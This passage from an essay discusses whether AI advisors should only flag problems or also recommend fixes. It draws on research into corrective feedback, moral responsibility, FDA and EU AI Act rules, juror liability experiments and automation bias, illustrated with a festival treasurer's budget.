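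Any kind of written feedback seems to help. Kang and Han's 2015 meta-analysis, *The Efficacy of Written Corrective Feedback in Improving L2 Written Accuracy*, pooled 21 studies and found an average effect of 0.54 standard deviations on grammatical accuracy. An effect of that size would move an otherwise average student up to about the 70th percentile. The effect depended on the students' proficiency, the setting and the type of writing, so a teacher can't use the average to decide whether to mark errors or correct them.

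In *Evidence on the Effectiveness of Comprehensive Error Correction in Second Language Writing* (2012), Van Beuningen, De Jong and Kuiken compared two kinds of feedback in a study of 268 secondary-school students in the Netherlands. Some students had their errors corrected, while others got only a mark and a code for the type of error. When the students later wrote something new, only those who had received corrections made fewer grammatical mistakes. The marks worked best for other mistakes, such as spelling.

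The simplest explanation is that students could fix their own spelling once they knew where the error was, by remembering the word or looking it up. Many couldn't work out the right grammar, so they learned from a mark only that they had failed. Yet teachers in the study that Coyne and colleagues cite were more likely to withhold the correction when a general rule covered the error, even though a rule helps only students who already know it well enough to apply it.

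Language students seem to learn more from spoken feedback when the teacher withholds the answer. Lyster and Saito's 2010 meta-analysis, *Oral Feedback in Classroom SLA*, covered 15 classroom studies with 827 learners. Prompts, in which the teacher gets the student to try again, had larger effects than recasts, in which the teacher repeats the student's sentence with the mistake corrected. But a recast is easy to miss. If a student says "he go home" and the teacher replies "yes, he goes home", the student may hear only agreement. Prompts may work better because students notice them, and corrections that an AI clearly labels wouldn't be easy to miss.

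### Choosing what to withhold

These results suggest that people learn from having a fix withheld when they can probably produce it themselves and will find out whether they got it right. A treasurer who knows how ranges work should be able to extend the sum unaided and then see that the new total matches the bank statement. Without that check, the treasurer might count row 13 twice, see the warning disappear, and wrongly conclude that the repair was correct. A flag-only advisor therefore teaches poorly if it never comments on the repair.

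Showing the fix teaches more than flagging alone when the person doesn't know enough to produce a fix, can see how the fix works, and has a reason to study it. The treasurer who has never written a formula, for example, could study two or three worked corrections and then try the next one alone. People also have to want to learn, because someone who only wants the report finished will paste a flagged formula into a chatbot and get the fix there, even if the checker won't provide one.

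*Designing Against Deskilling* (2026) takes another approach, giving people feedback on how they use an AI so that they hand less of the work over to it. That could help people who don't notice how often they ask for answers. But learners who hand over less still need problems they are capable of solving.

None of this protects the skill of finding faults, because the learners in these experiments already had the problem in front of them, and the language students' teachers had marked the mistakes. A treasurer could become very good at repairing flagged cells and still overlook an unflagged one. To stay good at finding faults, the treasurer has to search before seeing the flags, at least some of the time. The checker could hide its marks until the treasurer has gone through the sheet, then show which faults they missed. This would take longer, so it might suit one budget in five, or the weeks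 when a new treasurer is learning the job.

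## Who answers for the decision after a flag or a recommendation

If the festival's budget reaches the funder with a mistake in it, the committee will want to know who is responsible. This seems easy to settle when the AI only flagged a problem, because the treasurer chose the remedy and so answers for the result. A treasurer who had followed the AI's recommendation could blame the AI.

"Responsible" can mean several things, and Zeiser (2024) separates three in *Owning Decisions*. Accountability concerns who deserves blame or praise. Answerability concerns who can explain and justify the decision. Attributability concerns whose decision it was, meaning whose values it expresses. One person often has all three, but a manager can take the blame for an employee's decision, and a doctor who relied on an opaque AI may deserve blame for carelessness without being able to explain the treatment.

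### Whose values a recommendation expresses

Zeiser's main example is Susan, a recruiter with many applications and one job to offer. If she reads the applications herself, her choice reflects what she values in a candidate. She wants a diverse staff but sometimes puts specialist skills first, and she likes a good work ethic but is wary of workaholics. If an AI ranks the candidates and recommends a few, she may not know how it weighs experience against education. The argument then goes like this:

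1. A recommendation depends on value judgments about what to aim for, which means are acceptable, and how much the side effects matter.
2. A decision belongs to a person to the extent that it expresses that person's own value judgments.
3. If Susan follows the recommendation without understanding and endorsing the judgments behind it, the decision partly expresses values that she never adopted.
4. The decision is therefore less hers, even though she made the final choice and even if the AI got every fact right.

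This differs from overreliance because the advice need not be wrong. Zeiser also thinks Susan has to know what the AI treats as valuable, and that it isn't enough for her values to match the AI's by luck.

The argument applies well to the festival's overspend, where recommending cutting the travel bursaries means taking a position on priorities. If the treasurer accepts the cut without noticing this, the festival adopts a priority that nobody on the committee chose.

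However, the argument still allows for recommendations. Zeiser suggests that a tool could reveal its value judgments so that the user can endorse or reject them, or let the user adjust them. An advisor could write, "Cutting the bursaries keeps every performer's fee intact. Is that your priority?" Some value judgments are also too widely shared to matter. For example, few treasurers would feel that a formula for the omitted row imposed someone else's values on them.

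### The values behind a flag

Zeiser calls a system descriptive if it provides information without recommending an action. A tool that classifies a mole as potentially cancerous leaves the doctor and patient to decide whether to remove it, watch it or do nothing. This protects attributability better than a recommendation does, but Zeiser warns that descriptive information also reflects values. Somebody chose what the tool looks for, which data to train it on, and the confidence threshold for raising a flag.

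The last of these choices is easy to express in numbers. Suppose that missing a cancer does *m* times as much harm as a needless flag, and that a mole has a probability *p* of being cancerous. Staying silent then costs *p* × *m* on average, and flagging costs 1 − *p*. Flagging is better when

p > 1 ÷ (1 + m).

A designer who thinks a missed cancer is 99 times as bad as a needless flag should flag every mole with more than a 1% chance of cancer. A designer who thinks it is 19 times as bad should flag only those above 5%. A mole with a 3% chance gets a flag from the first designer's tool and none from the second's, although both designers agree on the facts. A doctor who sees no flag has accepted one designer's view of how much a missed cancer matters, probably without knowing it.

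People often rely on others' value judgments, for example when they trust a scientific study. Zeiser accepts that this is unavoidable but thinks AI makes it harder to see, because designers often build models by intuition and don't document their choices. He concludes that attributability may be a matter of degree. On this view, a flag-only advisor leaves more of the decision with the treasurer than a recommending one, and would leave still more if the treasurer could see and change its thresholds.

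### Code reviewers and auditors

Google's public guide to code review makes the developer who wrote a change responsible for fixing it. Reviewers don't have to design the fix or write the code, partly because the developer is closer to the code and may find a better solution. They can still give a direct instruction or suggest a few lines of code when that is more helpful. Under the guide, reviewers are also responsible for the code they approve, even if they left the fix to the developer.

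This rule assumes that the change has an author who understands it. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (Rahman, Alam and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 239 software practitioners from 31 countries about changes written largely by AI. Respondents didn't reject such changes outright, but they wanted a person to explain the code, answer questions and maintain it after it was merged. The paper also cites a study of 1,000 popular GitHub projects, 118 of which had a policy on AI. Of those policies, 78% allowed contributions made with AI, and 74% required human involvement.

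Without a rule about who answers for the decision, responsibility can fall to whoever happens to see the fix, as it did with the Meta reviewers who felt obliged to check AI patches.

Auditors have a stricter rule, which protects their judgment of the finished work. The code of ethics of the International Ethics Standards Board for Accountants (IESBA) describes a "self-review threat" as the risk that accountants won't properly evaluate their own earlier judgments or work when a current task depends on them. An auditor who designed a company's accounting system, for example, would later have to judge the figures it produced. If the client is a listed company, a bank or another public interest entity, the code forbids the audit firm from providing services that might create this threat to the audit.

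Even this code lets auditors give advice on matters that arise during the audit, such as proposing an entry to correct an error, as long as management makes the decision. An auditor could point out the omitted row and propose adding it to the total, but couldn't take over the bookkeeping and then audit the books.

An AI that reviews its own fix has a similar problem. Suppose an advisor doesn't know that the venue will return the festival's deposit. It proposes extending the total to include row 14, the treasurer accepts, and the advisor checks the sheet again and reports that the total is now correct. The second report seems to confirm the fix, but the advisor still doesn't know about the deposit's return. A second copy of the same model would probably make the same mistake. A better check would use something the first review didn't depend on, such as the venue's contract or a person who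 has read it.

A flag-only advisor can also end up in self-review, because the IESBA's definition covers earlier judgments as well as earlier work. If the treasurer relabels the total "without deposit" and the advisor compares the fix with its original diagnosis, it may flag B15 again, and the treasurer then has to overrule the same mistake a second time.

### How American regulators draw the line

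American law exempts some software for health professionals from regulation as a medical device. The FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) explains the agency's view of which software qualifies. There are four criteria:

- The software doesn't analyze medical images, signals from laboratory tests, or repeated measurements from devices such as heart monitors.
- It works with medical information, such as symptoms, test results and clinical guidelines.
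- It supports a health professional's decision, or makes recommendations about it, without directing it.
- It lets the professional review the basis for its recommendations, so that they don't rely mainly on the software.

The examples in the table come from the guidance the FDA (2026) reissued on January 29 and from *Clinical Decision Support Software, Final Guidance*, a presentation by two FDA officials, Faruq and Deoras (2026).

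| What the software does | How the FDA treats it |
|---|---|
| Warns a doctor that two drugs interact | Not a device, if the doctor can review the basis |
| Gives a doctor a ranked list of treatments | Not a device, if the doctor can review the basis |
| Recommends a specific antibiotic, when only one option is clinically appropriate | Fails the third criterion, but the FDA doesn't intend to enforce its device requirements |
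| Raises an alarm about possible sepsis or stroke | A device |
| Marks suspicious places on a mammogram | A device |

When the FDA decides whether to regulate software that advises doctors, it gives more weight to the kind of data the software uses, whether it narrows the choice to one answer, and how much time the doctor has to think than to whether it flags a problem or proposes a remedy. A ranked list of treatments can therefore be exempt from regulation even though an alarm that names no treatment can't. The FDA considers time because automation bias gets worse when people must act urgently. Software for patients or their caregivers doesn't qualify for the exemption, even if it only flags problems.

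In January 2026, the FDA changed its policy on software that recommends one specific treatment. Such software still fails the third criterion, but the FDA now says it won't enforce the requirements if only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other criteria. Before this, developers had a reason to add weak alternatives to a good recommendation so that it would count as a list.

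Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026), a law firm's summary, points out that the FDA hasn't explained how developers should decide, under the new policy, when a single recommendation is clinically appropriate. Two doctors may well disagree about whether a patient's infection leaves only one reasonable antibiotic. If the software shows only one drug, it has already made part of the decision for them.

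Device status determines which FDA requirements the manufacturer has to meet. It doesn't determine who is to blame when a treatment goes wrong, so a court can still find the doctor negligent.

### Human oversight in the EU

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires providers of high-risk AI systems to design them so that people can oversee them effectively. Those people must be able to understand the system's limits, stay alert to automation bias, disregard or reverse its output, and stop it. The requirement on automation bias covers systems that provide information or recommendations, so Article 14 still applies to a high-risk system that only flags problems.

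Article 26 also requires organizations that use these systems to assign oversight to people who have the necessary competence, training, authority and support. Recruitment software like Susan's generally counts as high-risk, so her employer couldn't meet this requirement by putting her name on the decision without giving her time to read the applications.

Article 6 of the Act does favor something close to flag-only design, because it exempts some systems from the high-risk category if they don't materially influence decisions. One exemption covers systems that improve work a person has already finished. Another covers systems that detect departures from earlier patterns of decisions, provided they don't replace or influence a completed human assessment without proper human review. A tool that checked Susan's finished shortlist for inconsistencies might qualify. But the exemptions don't apply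 to systems that profile people, and software that evaluates job applicants usually does.

The Act originally set August 2026 as the start date for most of these rules. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed delaying them, until as late as December 2027 for uses such as recruitment.

### When a flag counts against the person who overrides it

A recorded flag proves that somebody was warned. Michael Bernstein and colleagues tested how this affects people's views of a radiologist who misses something. In their experiment, described in Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025), more than 1,300 members of the public acted as jurors in hypothetical lawsuits, including one about a radiologist who had failed to see bleeding in a stroke patient's brain.

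| What the jurors learned about the AI | Share who sided with the patient |
|---|---|
| Nothing, because the case didn't mention AI | 56% |
| The AI also missed the bleeding | 50% |
| The AI also missed it, and jurors knew how often its negative results were wrong | About 33% |
| The AI found the bleeding | Nearly 75% |

The radiologist missed the bleeding in every version. When the AI correctly flagged it, the share of jurors who sided with the patient was nearly 20 percentage points higher than with no AI. When the AI also missed it, the share was 6 points lower than with no AI, a difference that could easily be chance. Jurors also considered a second case, about an abnormality in a patient's chest, and Bernstein and colleagues concluded that juries would judge radiologists more harshly for disagreeing with an AI that was right.

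The jurors' reaction may be reasonable. If software could detect the bleeding, it was presumably visible, and the radiologist had a specific reason to look again. But a trial is mostly about one flag that turned out to be right. In the earlier example of 10,000 mammograms, the software raised about 22 false alarms for every correct flag, and a radiologist who had dismissed all 22 would look much less careless to a jury that knew about them. Bernstein says people who learn about an AI's errors have more sympathy for radiologists who contradict it.

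People seem to defer less to a flag than to a recommendation, which is one of the main benefits of flags, but fear of a lawsuit could undo it. A radiologist who expects dismissed flags to be used as evidence in court may recall the patient to be safe.

Bernstein and other researchers then looked for a way to reduce this penalty. In *Radiologist-AI workflow can be modified to reduce the risk of medical malpractice claims*, 282 people considered a similar case in which the AI had correctly flagged a brain scan. When the radiologist had read the scan only once, after seeing the AI's result, 74.7% sided with the patient. The share was 52.9% when the radiologist had read it first without the AI and then again with it (p = 0.0002). The study appeared in *Nature Health* in March 2026, according to Penn State's *How AI integrated clinical workflow lowers medical liability perception*.

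So the order that helps people think for themselves may also protect them in court. This is slightly odd, because the radiologist who read the scan twice missed the bleeding both times, the second time despite a warning. The jurors seem to have given credit for effort. According to AJMC (2026), it's unknown whether a second reading would also help when the AI misses the problem. Both experiments used short written cases, whereas real jurors hear from experts and discuss the evidence with each other.

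### The cover that a recommendation provides

Overriding a recommendation can look bad too, but following one provides some protection. Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues (2026), in *How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability*, asked 1,202 American adults, 1,358 German adults and 248 German physicians about a cancer patient harmed by her chemotherapy. In the four versions of the case, the AI had recommended either a standard or a nonstandard dose, and her physician had either followed or rejected its advice. Each participant read one version and rated how far they agreed that other careful practitioners could have made the same decision.

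| Average rating, out of 7 | American adults | German adults | German physicians |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard dose, as the AI recommended | 5.45 | 5.24 | 6.03 |
| Standard dose, against the AI's advice | 5.03 | 4.94 | 5.79 |
| Nonstandard dose, as the AI recommended | 5.16 | 4.80 | 6.07 |
| Nonstandard dose, against the AI's advice | 4.74 | 4.73 | 5.31 |

For American adults, the AI's support added 0.42 points whichever dose the physician gave. In Germany, it made a significant difference to physicians only for the nonstandard dose, and to other adults only for the standard dose. These are modest effects from a single scenario, and every group's average was above the midpoint of the scale.

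A flag gives the user less protection from blame than a recommendation does. A treasurer who cut the bursaries because an AI recommended it can show the committee the recommendation, while one who received only a note about the overspend has a warning on record and nothing to support the choice of remedy. Neither group of researchers compared flags with recommendations, but their results suggest that flag-only design may shift blame toward the user. That would make responsibility clearer, though not necessarily fairer. Zeiser notes that blame usually presupposes knowledge and control, and a flag provides only some of the knowledge.

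### Does accountability make people check?

Holding people responsible can also make them more careful, which is useful because people can rely too much on an aid both when it flags something and when it stays silent (automation bias). In *Automation*, Skitka describes a flight simulation in which some students had only their instruments, while others also had an aid that announced events and told them what to do. When the aid failed to announce six events, students with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of them, compared with 0.18 for students without it. The aid also gave six wrong instructions, and students followed an average of 3.92 of them, although they knew that the other instruments were always accurate. Students with the aid still did better overall than those without it, because it was right most of the time.

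In *Accountability and Automation Bias* (2000), Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick tested whether holding people accountable reduces these errors. People who had to answer for their overall performance, or for the accuracy of their decisions, made fewer errors of both kinds. The benefit therefore seems to depend on what people have to answer for. If the committee holds the treasurer accountable for getting the report out on time, that may even encourage them to skip the checks.

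*Does Accountability and an Automation Decision Aid's Reliability Affect Human Performance* found a similar benefit among 52 students who identified targets in a simulated combat task. Students made more errors with an aid that was right 60% of the time than with one that was right 80% of the time, but this difference disappeared among those whom the researchers held accountable.

Professionals may respond differently. In *Automation Bias* (Mosier, Skitka and colleagues, 1998), experienced airline pilots flew simulated flights, and telling some of them that they would be accountable had no significant effect. Perhaps professional pilots feel responsible whatever an experimenter tells them. Pilots who already felt accountable for how they used the automation checked it more often and made fewer errors. This doesn't prove that feeling accountable made them check more, since conscientious pilots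 might both feel more accountable and check more.

Adding a second person isn't a reliable substitute. Skitka, Mosier and colleagues also found that two-person crews were as likely as people working alone to miss unannounced events and to follow wrong instructions. Training people about automation bias made them less likely to follow wrong instructions, but no less likely to miss events. This is discouraging for flag-only advisors, because people most need to find the problems that the advisor doesn't flag.

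*What is Wrong With Automation Bias?* (Jovchevski, Buijsman and Neerincx, 2026) distinguishes two failures that call for different responses. In weak automation bias, which the paper associates with negligence, a person follows the machine without looking at available evidence against it. In strong automation bias, the person sees the contrary evidence but gives up their own judgment in favor of what they take to be a higher authority. For example, one treasurer might never open the venue's contract, while another reads that the deposit is refundable but still extends the total because the checker flagged it. Accountability for checking might get the first treasurer to read the contract, but the second needs to know that the committee will support a well-founded decision to overrule the checker.

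### Deciding who does what

When an advisor only flags a problem, someone else chooses the remedy, and the choice mostly expresses that person's values. Flag-only design doesn't determine who should make that choice. The treasurer can extend a sum alone, but the committee should probably decide on a cut to the bursaries, no matter who received the flag.

The other duties need an explicit decision, whichever kind of advisor the festival uses.

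| Duty | A reasonable arrangement for the festival |
|---|---|
| Reading the flags | The treasurer, before each report goes to the funder |
| Dismissing a flag | The treasurer, with a one-line reason |
| Choosing a remedy that depends on priorities | The committee |
| Checking the repair | A second person who has the contracts and bank statements |
| Looking for problems the checker can't detect | The treasurer, before seeing the flags |
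| Setting the checker's thresholds | The committee, with advice from an accountant |

The one-line reason protects the treasurer as well as the festival, because it shows that somebody considered the flag. Without a note such as "Deposit refundable, see contract", the record shows only that they had a warning and dismissed it.

Whoever assigns these duties must also provide enough time for them. Jovchevski and colleagues argue that errors caused by an unreasonable workload may not count as automation bias. If the committee hands the treasurer 107 flags an hour before the deadline, the committee bears much of the blame for any error the treasurer misses.

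A company that makes a flag-only checker is still responsible for how well the checker detects problems, and for telling customers how often it is wrong and which kinds of faults it never looks for. This is true even if the company chose the design mainly because it leaves the customer to blame for every remedy.
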